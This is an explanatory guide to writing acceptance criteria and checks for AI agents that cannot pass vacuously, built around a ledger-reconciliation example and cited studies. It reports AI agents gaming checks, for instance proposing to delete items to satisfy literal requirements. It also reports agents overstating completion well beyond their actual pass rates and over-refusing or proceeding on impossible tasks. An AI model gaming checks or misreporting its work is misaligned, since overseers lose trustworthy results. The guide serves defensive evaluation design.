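# How to write acceptance criteria for AI agents that cannot be satisfied vacuously

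## What it means to satisfy a criterion vacuously

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, calling software tools and changing records. An acceptance criterion is a condition that the agent's output or conduct must meet before someone accepts the work. The term comes from software engineering, where teams attach such conditions to a requested feature. According to *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026), they are meant to make the conditions for meeting a requirement more explicit and easier to verify. A criterion passes vacuously when it passes for a reason unrelated to the work it should certify, usually because the thing to examine is missing.

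Suppose an agent receives a company's ledger, the record of its income and spending, with 400 transactions. The task designer has planted 12 errors in the ledger and kept a list of them. The agent must reconcile the ledger by finding and correcting the entries that disagree with the company's invoices and bank statements, and it must explain each correction in writing.

A bookkeeper writing acceptance criteria for this would probably start with two:

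- Total debits equal total credits.
- Every transaction has a category, such as rent, wages or travel.

Both are sensible. Double-entry bookkeeping records each movement of money once as a debit and once as a credit, so unequal totals mean there is an error. If a transaction has no category, the work is unfinished.

Now suppose the agent deletes all 400 transactions. This destroys the company's books but meets both criteria. Debits equal credits because both total zero. The category criterion passes because "every transaction has a category" is false only if some transaction lacks one, and an empty ledger has no transactions. In symbols, ∀x∈S: P(x) means the same as ¬∃x∈S: ¬P(x), and the second form is true when S is empty. Programming languages follow the same convention. Python's `all` function, for example, returns `True` for an empty list.

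This fault has occurred in released software. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a catalogue of 69 small agent tasks, each with an automatic check that decides when the agent is done. One task gives the agent a set of transactions that fail to reconcile. Its check tested only the two conditions above, so for three releases it would have passed an empty ledger. The written instructions forbade the agent to delete rows, but an agent can ignore a prohibition in its prompt, and nothing tested whether it had obeyed.

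### Checks and their two error rates

An artifact is whatever the agent produces or changes, such as a file, a database state, a report or a program. In the ledger task, it is the corrected ledger and the written explanations. A check is the procedure that decides whether a criterion holds. Code, a model or a person can run it. The distinction between criterion and check matters because a check may test only part of what a good prose criterion requires.

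A check can make two kinds of error. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of defective outputs that it passes, and the false-reject rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

α = P(check passes | output is defective)

β = P(check refuses | output is correct)

Suppose a tester collects 50 ledgers with known faults and 50 correct ones. If the check passes 10 of the faulty ledgers and rejects 2 of the correct ones, α is 0.20 and β is 0.04.

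A useless check can have a perfect α or a perfect β. A check that refuses everything has an α of zero because it never accepts bad work, but no agent could ever finish a task under it. A check that accepts everything has a β of zero because it never rejects good work. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider the second kind worse because it certifies broken work.

False rejects are also easier to overlook. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write checks for other agents' work, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a check that passed all the tests the model then wrote for it. On hidden cases, the check rejected 4 of 9 correct outputs. The tool being called had an optional setting with a default value, but the check required callers to set it explicitly. Every successful example in the model's own tests set it explicitly, so the tests didn't expose the mistake.

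An error rate is also uninformative when the test contains no cases where that error could occur. One batch of test outputs in *Bounded Loops* consisted of 38 defective artifacts and no correct ones. "False rejects: 0" would be true of that batch, but only because there were no correct artifacts for the check to reject. Bhardwaj and colleagues noticed this and put "not measured" in their results table, although their text still gives the figure as zero a little later.

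Even when measured honestly, α is only an average over the defective outputs the tester thought to collect. If all 50 faulty ledgers contain a wrong amount, the sample includes no empty ledger, and the bookkeeper's two criteria may score quite well. An agent that submits an empty ledger every time will still have every one accepted, whatever the measured rate was.

### Where the idea comes from

Hardware engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone had AI agents to check. Chip designers use model checking, in which a program explores the states a design can reach and decides whether a stated property holds throughout. A typical property is that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that a system that never generates a request satisfies this property.

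The formula AG(req ⇒ AF ack) means that in every reachable state, if there is a request, an acknowledgment follows on every path from there. If no reachable state contains a request, the "if" part is never true, so the formula holds regardless of the rest. The model checker would then report success even if the circuit that sends acknowledgments were missing.

Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure, after the antecedent, or "if" part, of a conditional. In 1997, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure Gurfinkel and Chechik quote. The IBM team added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the engineers' assumptions about the design's environment. Much of the later research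 concerns detecting vacuous passes, for instance by replacing part of a formula and checking whether the verdict changes.

The 20% figure is one laboratory's summary of its own experience, and it describes first runs, before anyone had cleaned up the specifications. The second half of the finding, that none of the vacuous passes at IBM were harmless, is probably more useful, since an engineer might have expected to dismiss most of them.

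*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines clauses that forbid certain kinds of access to a computer system. A clause counts as sound if it does not forbid any request that the system grants. Of 113 hand-written clauses, 12 (about 11%) covered no requests, so they passed the soundness check trivially. One rule restricted "Registered Private Receivers" in a document system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. Three independent formalisations of that rule were faithful to its wording but covered no requests. An analyst reading any of them would have believed that a restriction was in force.

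Neither percentage applies to acceptance criteria for agents, which are looser and more varied specifications. But the percentages do suggest that competent people write vacuous conditions fairly often and cannot tell from the verdict that they have done so. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes the same problem for agents. The automatic checks around a deployed agent record little more than one verdict each, so a vacuous pass looks the same in the record as a meaningful one.

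### A definition for agents, and a short proof

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a check as vacuous if P(∅) is true, where P is the condition the check tests and ∅ is the state in which the agent's artifacts are absent or empty. This definition is easy to apply, because anyone can run the check in that state and see whether it passes.

They then prove that any vacuous check will accept some agent which has done none of the task. The proof simply builds that agent:

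1. The agent deletes the artifact. This breaks no access rule, because an agent that is supposed to work on an artifact needs permission to change it.
2. The artifact is now in the state ∅.
3. P(∅) is true by the definition of a vacuous check, so the check passes.
4. The surrounding system records a pass on the first attempt, and nothing later in the process can distinguish it from a pass that another agent earned by working.

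The argument shows only that such an agent exists, and a real agent may not behave like it. But there is some evidence that agents easily think of deletion. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave five agent programs the stated purpose of various tasks and asked for edits that would meet the literal requirement but defeat its intent. In three unrelated tasks, the agents proposed deleting the offending item instead of repairing it.

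An agent's work normally has to meet all of its criteria at once, so a single criterion that fails on ∅ makes the whole set fail there and stops an agent that deletes everything. For the ledger, "the file contains at least one transaction" would be enough, but it would not stop an agent that keeps one compliant transaction and deletes the remaining 399. The repaired check in the published case therefore holds the identifiers of the original transactions and fails if any of them is missing. This type of requirement is an existence obligation, which means that the thing to be checked must be present, in a stated amount, before anything else about it counts.

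Setting the required amount takes judgment. If a ledger contains a genuine duplicate, the correct repair is to remove a row. A check that requires all 400 rows, meant to prevent false accepts, would then reject correct work.

### When the agent is not the cause

In the ledger case the agent makes the artifact empty, but a check can also examine none of the contents of a full artifact.

The clearest example is another task from the same catalogue. Its check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, which courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing. The check read a reference file of known law reporters (the published series in which court decisions appear) and built a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file. It then scanned the document for matches to the pattern and compared each match with the reference file.

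Bhardwaj and colleagues gave a citation check a document citing a made-up case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100, and the check passed it without examining the citation. The check used the same list of reporters to find citations and to validate them, so it could not find a citation to a reporter missing from the list. Because it found no citations, it found no invalid ones and passed the document. It was also more likely to miss a fabricated citation than a real one, because a fabricated citation is more likely to name a reporter that the list lacks.

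Bhardwaj and colleagues call this an exact instance of their definition, but the fit seems inexact. The definition refers to an absent or empty artifact, whereas here the document was present and contained a citation, but the set of things the check examined was empty. Vacuous satisfaction is better defined by whether that set is empty, because running the check on an empty file would not have revealed the problem here, while running it on a file with one invented citation would have.

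A check can also pass vacuously because of a fault in the system that runs it. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that decided whether a new version of a monitoring system could be released. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although one of its parts had run 0 of its 2 checks and another had run 6 of 8, because a database they needed had not started up properly. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so when there were no results, it counted zero violations and reported a pass. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign of trouble was that the gate finished quickly, which is easy to mistake for good news.

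Jeon repaired the gate by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run failed. The account covers one anonymised system and comes from the person who repaired it, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is. It does show that an acceptance process needs a separate verdict for checks that did not run, because if the only options are pass and fail, they will often be recorded as passes.

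Careful reading does not reliably catch vacuous criteria. Each line of the original ledger check was right, since debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories. But both conditions range over a collection that nobody has shown to contain anything. In code, a programmer can put the test inside a loop over the items, so the test never runs if the collection is empty. Or the programmer can gather the offending items into a list and require that the list be empty. This second form looks unconditional, but an empty collection satisfies it too.

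Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a scanner to find this pattern in their own suite of 2,811 test functions, and the first version detected only the loop. The scan eventually found 14 vacuous tests. One author had spent the day fixing the same fault elsewhere and then written one of the 14. Three were security tests, including one that was meant to check that no tool accepts a file path. It still passed after the team disabled tool registration, because there were no tools left to check.

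### The agent that did nothing

The best-known case from agent evaluation comes from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark in which an agent acts as a customer service representative. In its airline section, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes bookings. The grading compares the final state of the airline's database with the state a correct solution would leave.

Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 are impossible on purpose. The customer wants something that the agent cannot properly provide, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged and therefore passes all 19, scoring 38% on every run. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a public repository from the Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, includes code to reproduce this result.

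*TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard for the same benchmark, lists 26 entries based on models from 2025, and 13 of them score below the idle agent's 38%. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 36% in the better of its two entries, and one using GPT-5 reached 48% in one entry and 30% in another. The comparison is rough because the Princeton runs were separate from the idle agent's. But if the tasks and grading were the same, the agent that scored 30% passed 15 tasks, and it must have failed at least 4 that it could have passed by staying silent.

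The idle agent satisfied the criteria vacuously, even though the database existed and leaving it alone was correct in these tasks. The tasks should certify that an agent can recognise an improper request and decline it, but the idle agent neither read the request nor declined anything. The grading did not distinguish refusing a request from doing nothing. Similarly, in the ledger task, an agent that makes no corrections passes the criterion "every correction has a written explanation". This is why it is useful to test a set of criteria with a null agent, one that does nothing.

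The Illinois group has since released a patch that keeps an idle agent from scoring as high as 38%. A smaller version of the problem remains in the benchmark's retail section. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official scorer still passed 5 of 115 retail tasks on an empty run, because the correct solution to those tasks requires no database change and no answer.

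In the same test, the scorer was quite strict in other respects. When the experimenters corrupted a single database write in a successful run, the run's score fell from 1 to 0. So a check can catch a small error in completed work and still pass when no work was done.

The benchmark had other problems besides vacuity. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline section lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known grading or specification problems, such as wrong answer keys. In its *τ-Bench* repository, Sierra Research now promotes a successor, τ³-bench, with more than 75 task fixes.

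### Weak checks and wrong measures

It is tempting to call any check vacuous if it lets bad work through. That blurs together faults which need different repairs.

A weak check examines the right thing but misses some of its defects. A ledger with all 400 transactions and equal debits and credits can still contain two $90 errors that cancel each other out, or a wage payment recorded as travel. Requiring the transactions to exist would not catch these errors, because the transactions are all there. The check needs further conditions, such as a comparison of each amount with its invoice.

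Bhardwaj and colleagues do not always distinguish vacuous checks from weak ones. They describe all 47 defective checks in their catalogue as vacuous, but by their own count, 2 rejected correct work and 11 reported a failure by the agent as a malfunction of the check. The other 34 accepted defective work, but some of these were weak in the ordinary sense. For example, a check on confidentiality agreements required a certain heading, and it passed a document in which the obligation under that heading was present but reversed.

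Researchers in formal verification have a cleaner way to separate vacuous criteria from weak ones. *VerusEval* (2026) studies contracts, which are formal statements of what a program must do, written by language models for a proof tool called Verus. Fewer than half of the contracts that Verus accepted could be proved equivalent to a reference contract. The others are not necessarily wrong, because a proof may be missing for many reasons. The study therefore runs a separate triviality check, and a contract that fails it is vacuous. A contract that passes may still be too weak, but showing this requires other evidence, such as a concrete case where the contract gives the wrong answer.

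A check can also be demanding, examine something that exists, and still measure the wrong thing. One check in the *Bounded Loops* catalogue treats prose as readable if its sentences average 25 words or fewer. The catalogue acknowledges that this is only a proxy. Sentences can be short and nonsensical or long and clear. If a criterion for the ledger required each explanation to be at least 50 words long, a padded and mistaken explanation would pass, while "Invoice 311 was entered twice, so I removed the duplicate" would fail. Raising the minimum would make the problem worse. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* adds that a check can detect exactly what it is named for and still have no connection with whether the product reaches users in working order.

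Another problem close to vacuous satisfaction is what Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, where a check relies on a value that the agent supplies. If the ledger check reads the number of corrected errors from the agent's own summary, the agent can write "12" there regardless of what it has done. An existence obligation doesn't help, because the number is present, so the check has to count the corrections itself.

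These faults are not always easy to tell apart. Another check in the catalogue required a runbook, a set of instructions for operating a computer system, to contain seven headings, and it passed a runbook that had all seven with nothing under them. The check could be called weak, since it did examine the headings, but it didn't test for the instructions, which were the purpose of the runbook. The repair was to require some content under each heading. When it is unclear which fault a check has, it usually helps to decide what its author cared about, remove only that from a good output, and run the check again.

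## Turning a task description into requirements that can fail

In the ledger task, the agent must reconcile the ledger with the invoices and bank statements and explain each correction. A bookkeeper would know what to do, but this description doesn't settle whether an agent has failed if it corrects 11 of the 12 errors, or if it corrects all 12 and also rewrites some entries that were right. Acceptance criteria have to settle such cases before the agent starts.

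Suppose 11 of the planted errors are wrong amounts, dates or categories. The twelfth is invoice 311, which someone entered twice under different transaction identifiers.

### Five steps

1. List what must exist, and how much of it.
2. List what must change.
3. List what must stay unchanged.
4. Split every requirement that makes more than one claim.
5. For each requirement, describe one output that should fail it.

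Existence obligations come first because the later requirements depend on them. Each has a floor, or minimum count. The corrected ledger must hold at least 399 transactions, one fewer than before, because the agent should remove one copy of invoice 311. The file of explanations must hold at least 12 entries.

The author also has to decide what verdict a missing file produces. Bhardwaj and colleagues base the verdict on who was supposed to supply the file. If the corrected ledger is missing, the agent has failed. If the check's own copy of the invoices is missing, the verdict should be "could not run", because nobody can judge the agent's work. In their catalogue, 24 checks wrongly reported "could not run" when the agent's file was empty or malformed. As a result, 84 of 233 test outputs dropped out of the error count, and the false-accept rate for the rest looked perfect.

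An untouched copy of the original ledger has 400 transactions, so it passes the first floor. The second step therefore lists what must change. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which builds training tasks for agents, report in *Who Grades the Graders?* that weak existence checks let agents submit blank templates or unedited files and still score over 80%. For the ledger, each of the 11 wrong entries must end up with the amount, date and category on its invoice, and one copy of invoice 311 must be gone. Describing the end state is better than describing the action, because "The agent edited transaction 118" would be true even if the agent replaced one wrong amount with another.

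People tend to skip the third step, because a task description is about what should change. Here, all 398 transaction identifiers outside the duplicate pair must survive, along with one of the pair. The 387 other entries that were already right must keep every field unchanged. The invoices and bank statements must also stay as they were. Otherwise an agent could reconcile the ledger by editing an invoice to match a wrong entry.

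Checking any of this requires a copy of the original files, which the author must save before the run. One task Bhardwaj and colleagues studied asks an agent to put commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) into a standard format. An agent trying to defeat the task rewrote a message that was already in the right format. The team first classified this as something no automatic check could detect, then found that a record of which messages were correct at the start was enough to detect it. Three other findings they had classified the same way also turned out to be checkable.

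The fourth step matters most for the explanations. "Explain each correction" contains at least three claims: every correction has an explanation, the explanation identifies the transaction and the document behind the change, and the reason it gives is right. An agent can meet the first two and fail the third. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) split requirements this way in a Verification Contract, which a person approves before any code exists. Their example splits the requirement that users can read only the documents they own into four claims that a test could refute, such as "an expired token is rejected". The contract also lists the evidence needed to support these claims.

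Their example also records as an open question whether an administrator may read everything. Splitting a requirement often exposes questions like this. Many bookkeepers never delete an entry and instead cancel it with an opposite one. That would leave 401 transactions in the ledger, including both copies of invoice 311, and a check written for deletion would reject the result. The requirement needs to specify one method or allow both. Sion and April did not test whether such contracts improve results, since the verifiers in their experiment worked directly from the specification.

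Splitting a requirement into separately scored items can hide a serious error if the scores are then averaged. Shi and colleagues took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in a correct answer to each. None of the 38 automatic graders failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the grader missed the error. In the other 13 an individual item caught it, but because the scores were averaged, the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. They advise making the core facts hard gates, so that one wrong headline figure fails the whole piece of work. In the ledger task, a missing transaction should also fail the work, however good the explanations are.

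The last step tests whether the author has written a requirement at all. "Handle the ledger carefully" sounds like one, but it is hard to name an output that clearly violates it. The others are easier:

- For surviving identifiers, a ledger that lacks transaction 57 and is otherwise correct.
- For corrected entries, a ledger with ten right amounts and one that is still wrong.
- For unchanged source documents, an invoice edited to agree with the ledger.
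- For explanations, "Corrected transaction 118 after review."

As far as possible, each example should break only one requirement. An empty ledger breaks nearly all of them, so rejecting it is weak evidence that the amount check works. The example should also actually be wrong. In one of the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the result defective. The check correctly passed it because the two numbers are equal.

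### Moving requirements out of the prompt

Putting one of these requirements in the agent's instructions only makes a violation less likely. If nothing checks for the violation, the work can still pass, as with the published ledger task, whose prompt forbade deleting rows.

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often agents miss instructions they can see. It used SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files. A language model extracted 509 separate directions from the material visible to the agents, though these may not cover everything the instructions required. Seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions, so even the best model missed more than one in eight.

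To turn requirements into checks, the author can search the prompt for every "must", "only" and "do not", ask how the final files would differ if the agent disobeyed, and write a check for that difference. The requirement should also stay in the prompt, because an agent can't be expected to follow an instruction it never received. Some violations don't change the files. For example, if an agent emails suppliers when told not to, the ledger will look the same as if it had obeyed, so the check has to read the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls.

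### Checks that let the agent supply the answer

Bhardwaj and colleagues formally define the self-attested check, in which the agent supplies the value that decides the result. A check on a subject s computes Q(f(s)), where f extracts a value from s and Q tests that value. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) whether or not the property being checked holds.

When a ledger check relies on the agent's own count of its corrections, f reads that count from the summary and Q tests whether it is 12.

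Such a check is unsound because a subject that lacks the property can set f(s) to any value that Q accepts, and so pass. Q must accept at least one value, or no subject could ever pass.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found an instance in their own software, which requires every passing verdict to include a written reason. The check stripped whitespace from the reason and tested whether any text remained. But Python lets a programmer define a new kind of string with its own version of the stripping operation, and the check ran that version. An empty string whose version returned "looks-fine" therefore passed, and the software accepted a verdict with no reason. The existing test also passed because it called the same operation on the same string. Two AI auditors that had not written the code found this fault and two similar ones in unrelated parts of the system. The fault can therefore recur in very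 different code, but these cases don't show how common it is.

The fix was to call Python's built-in operation directly, because the string cannot replace it. More generally, the check should read a value that the agent does not control. For the ledger, that means comparing the submitted file with the copy saved before the run. The saved copy, the reference invoices and the check's code must be stored where the agent cannot write, because an agent that can change any of them still controls the result indirectly.

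Tests that an agent writes for its own work raise a milder version of the problem. Sion and April had agents build software services and test them, then planted 46 faults. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation caught more of the faults than the builder's tests did. The original programs were correct, so the builder's tests fell short because they missed some of the ways the parts interact, not because they were concealing errors. Using a verifier from a different AI company did not improve detection further.

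### Who decides that the work is finished

The simplest self-attested check is to accept the agent's statement that it is done. Li and colleagues found that, across the seven models, agents' claimed completion rates were 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than their pass rates on the official tests. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which claimed to have completed every task but passed 71.3% of them.

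The upper end of that range is less certain. Li and colleagues state that every valid run without their system ended with the agent claiming completion, so the gap should equal the failure rate. It does for three models, but for the other four the reported gap is about 7 to 14 points smaller. Those agents may sometimes have stopped without claiming success, or the figures may contain an error. If every run did end with a claim of completion, the largest gap would be 47.1 points.

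Their remedy, a system called SpecHarness, lets an agent propose that the work is complete but gives it no power to grant completion. They call this separation specification authority. It works in roughly this order:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the visible instructions into a list of obligations, each linked to the sentence it came from.
2. An obligation can block completion only if it is mandatory and has a reliable check. Vague or subjective ones remain as advice to the agent.
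3. The agent works as usual and may propose actions, repairs or completion. It cannot write to the record of which obligations it has met.
4. Separate checks inspect the files and enter a pass or a failure in that record. If a file changes later, earlier passes that depended on it expire.
5. The system grants completion when every mandatory obligation has a current pass.

The expiry rule matters for the ledger because an agent could pass the balance check and then alter an amount while writing its explanations. When Li and colleagues switched the rule off and made 248 such changes, the outdated pass remained usable every time.

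With the full system, the average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of runs that the process accepted but the official tests failed fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. Some of this improvement came from sources other than the authoritative record, because the agents also received feedback and a chance to make repairs, and they used about 1.5 times as many tokens. When Li and colleagues removed only the record, the share of wrongly accepted runs for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 6.9% to 25.3%, while its pass rate fell from 85.1% to 81.6%. So the record seems to matter mainly for rejecting false claims of success, and less for getting the work done.

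### Tasks that may be impossible

All of this assumes that the agent can do the work. Suppose the invoice for transaction 217 is missing, and the bank statement shows only a single payment covering several invoices. The agent can see that the entry is wrong but can't find the right amount. If the criteria require 12 corrected entries, the agent can pass only by guessing that amount.

Agents already tend to continue with tasks they cannot complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful run had used. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible. Depending on the model, the agents still went ahead with an average of 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks.

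Simply accepting refusals would create the opposite problem, because an agent could pass by doing nothing, as the idle agent did on 19 airline tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires both that the agent not carry out the critical action and that it finish with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. An agent fails if it stops silently or if it does the forbidden thing while expressing doubts about it.

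An agent could still meet both conditions by refusing everything. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counters this with matched pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instructions and tools, but something in the environment makes one of them impossible. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it completes the possible task and declines the impossible one. An agent that always refuses therefore scores zero on pairs, even though it scores 100% on the impossible tasks.

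After they added an instruction about when to abstain, correct refusals rose from 61.7% to 68.3%, but completion of the possible tasks fell from 68.3% to 63.3%, and success on pairs fell slightly. With 60 pairs, these changes are only a few tasks each, so the experiment is weak evidence that such instructions do harm, but it does show why a refusal rate is misleading on its own.

To label a task impossible, Luo and colleagues require more than a failed attempt. They identify the requirement that the agent cannot meet and the evidence for this, look for other permitted routes, and confirm that undoing the change makes the task solvable again. An agent's refusal can meet a similar standard. For transaction 217, the criteria could be:

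- The agent names the transaction and the missing invoice.
- The invoice really is absent, which the check confirms for itself.
- The trace shows that the agent searched the invoice folder and opened the bank statement.
- Transaction 217 is unchanged.
- The agent has made every other correction.

The last condition prevents an agent from abandoning the whole task because of one obstacle. One of the pairs by Luo and colleagues involves outdoor work that must be postponed if the temperature reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40% or the wind may exceed 20 mph. In the impossible version, the chance of rain is unavailable. The agent should still report the nearest weather station, the temperature and the wind, and decline only to make the final decision. The missing information must also affect that decision, as it does here with a forecast temperature of 93°F. At 96°F, the work would have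 to be postponed whatever the chance of rain, so a refusal would be wrong.

Tasks can also be wrongly labeled impossible. When people reviewed 283 of the tasks by Cheng and colleagues, they confirmed that over 94% were impossible. For the rest, a criterion that requires refusal could fail an agent that completed the task legitimately.

### When a requirement rejects good work

Each step so far makes the criteria stricter, and they can easily become too strict. A floor of 400 transactions, for example, would forbid removing the duplicate. If the designer overlooked a genuine thirteenth error, requiring 387 entries to stay unchanged would fail an agent that fixes it. Sending unexpected changes to a person is probably better than rejecting them automatically.

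Bhardwaj and colleagues assume their reference list is incomplete. Their check rejects only what contradicts the list, so a software release is not rejected just because it is missing. This lets some fabrications through, but a check that treats the list as complete will reject real items as soon as the list is out of date.

People who write checks seem to notice when a check is too lenient more readily than when it is too strict. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults in their checks by reading them and trying inputs by hand. The documentation already mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but Bhardwaj and colleagues give a plausible explanation: an author who knows that a check misses something will often leave a comment, but usually never imagined the valid outputs that the check rejects. Shi and colleagues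 describe such a rejection in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. An agent that schedules a meeting successfully but with a small timing offset can score zero, the same as an agent that never tried.

Stricter requirements can also reduce wrong acceptances while making overall results worse. In a variant of SpecHarness, Li and colleagues let obligations block completion without first confirming that their checks were reliable. Wrongly accepted runs fell from 6.9% to 5.7%, but the overall pass rate also fell, from 85.1% to 79.3%, and the agent failed more of the tasks it had passed without SpecHarness.

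Replacing a judgement with a rule causes a different kind of loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this throughout their catalogue, arguing that it puts the judgement in one place, where others can inspect it. But their limit on average sentence length would pass "Amount wrong. Fixed now." as a readable explanation. Their rule for a measurable objective requires a number, a unit and a deadline, but doesn't test whether the target is worth reaching. Their rule for a complete privacy policy checks for six required phrases, but not whether the company does what they describe.

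A rule like this is useful if another requirement covers what it leaves out. "The explanation states the old amount, the new amount and the invoice number" doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound, but a separate requirement can. Mean sentence length is a poor choice for the ledger because it measures little of what an accountant needs from an explanation.

### Choosing a method for each requirement

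Shi and colleagues start from a list of requirements written by professionals. They turn every item that code can decide accurately into a deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict for the same input, and leave the rest to a model judge. One reason to use code first is that model judges can be inconsistent. Theirs scored three identical copies of one output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. But a coded check covers only what its author thought to test, and it often rejects valid work that takes an unexpected form.

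When a code check and a model judge evaluate the same work, the work should pass only if both accept it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge in this way cannot raise the false-accept rate, however poor the judge is, because any work that passes both has also passed the code check. It can, however, raise the false-reject rate. If acceptance by either one were enough, adding the judge could raise the false-accept rate but not the false-reject rate.

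The table also uses property-based tests, which check a general rule against many generated inputs, and contracts, which set formal conditions on what the agent does during a run.

| Ledger requirement | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 399 transactions and 12 explanations exist | Deterministic check | Code can count them |
| The 398 identifiers outside the duplicate pair survive, with one of the pair | Deterministic check | Code can compare them with the saved copy |
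| The 11 wrong entries now match their invoices | Deterministic check | The correct values are known |
| The 387 other correct entries keep every field | Deterministic check, then human review of any difference | A difference may be a real error that the designer missed |
| The corrections do not depend on the order of the rows | Property | One ledger cannot show this, so the test needs many generated ones |
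| The agent never edits an invoice or bank statement | Contract | An agent could edit a file and restore it before the end |
| The agent opens the relevant invoice before changing an entry | Contract | The order of actions appears only in the trace |
| Each explanation gives the transaction, the document, and the old and new values | Deterministic check | These are exact values |
| The stated reason supports the correction | Rubric item | Good reasons can take many forms |
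| A document that the agent reports missing is missing | Deterministic check | Code can look for the file without relying on the agent |
| The missing document makes the correction impossible | Human review | It is hard to list every alternative route in advance |
| An accountant could act on the explanations | Human review of a sample | This depends on the needs of the people who will use them |

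## Writing property-based tests

A single ledger cannot show whether an agent's corrections depend on the order of the rows, or whether the agent would find a kind of error that this ledger doesn't contain. Property-based tests provide some evidence on both, because they try one general rule on many inputs. Each test has three parts:

- a rule, or property, that should hold for every valid input
- a generator, which produces the inputs, usually at random
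- a shrinker, which reduces a failing input to a simpler one that still fails

*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) illustrates property-based tests with a function that reverses a list. An ordinary test would check that reversing 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 2, 1. A property-based test can't specify the expected list in advance, because a generator chooses the input. The tester could write a second reversal function to predict the answer, but that would take as much work as the original and might repeat its mistakes. Hughes instead requires that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and the testing tool tries this on 100 random lists. This rule is weak, because a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it.

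Hughes demonstrates shrinking by testing the false rule that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. The first list that breaks the rule may be long, so the tool removes elements and lowers numbers for as long as the rule still fails. It almost always ends with [0, 1]. Everything in that list contributes to the failure, which makes the cause much easier to find.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form of such a test:

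∀x∈X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here x is an input, f(x) is the program's output, P is the rule, and pre is a precondition that picks out the valid inputs. The test samples x because there are usually too many inputs to try. The property is a conditional, like the chip designers' rule about requests and acknowledgments, so it also holds if no sampled input meets the precondition.

### Four kinds of rule

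Hughes's main example is a binary search tree, which stores values under keys much as a dictionary stores definitions under words. At each branching point, smaller keys go to the left and larger ones to the right. A program can insert a key, delete one, look one up or merge two trees.

A validity property requires every operation to leave a well-formed tree. After an insertion, for example, the keys must still be in order. These properties are easy to write, but they would all pass if every operation returned an empty tree, or if the insertion function deleted the key instead.

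Postconditions describe what must be true after a single call. After the program inserts a key into a tree, looking up that key must return the new value, and looking up any other key must return whatever it returned before. Without the clause about other keys, an insertion that threw away the rest of the tree would pass.

A metamorphic property states how the results of two related calls should compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the right result for either call. Hughes first tried the rule that inserting two keys in either order gives the same tree. The tool found a counterexample with two equal keys, where order matters because the later value replaces the earlier one. Hughes allowed for that, but the rule failed again because the two orders can produce trees with the same contents but different shapes. The final version compares only the contents.

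A model-based property compares the program with a much simpler version of itself. Hughes models a tree as a sorted list of keys and values. Inserting a key into the tree and then listing the contents must give the same result as listing the contents first and then inserting the key into that list.

Hughes then planted a different bug in each of eight copies of the program and ran all the properties on them.

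| Kind of property | Bugs missed, of 8 | Mean tests to failure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 5 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Postcondition | 0 | 77 | 7.1 to 245 |
| Metamorphic | 0 | 56 | 2.4 to 714 |
| Model-based | 0 | 5.8 | 3.1 to 9.8 |

The timings leave out one bug, which made insertion create duplicate keys. The generator built its trees with the same insertion function, so it produced malformed trees, and the properties for deletion and merging failed although that code was correct. Hughes therefore recommends a separate property to check that every generated input is valid, so that a fault in the generator isn't mistaken for a fault in the work being tested.

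Model-based properties found bugs in fewer tests mainly because they checked more of each result. One bug in merging took an average of 50 tests to find with a postcondition and 8.4 with a model-based property, although the two properties are logically equivalent. The postcondition checks only one random key in the merged tree, so a test often runs the faulty code but passes because the bug didn't affect that key, while the model-based property compares the whole result.

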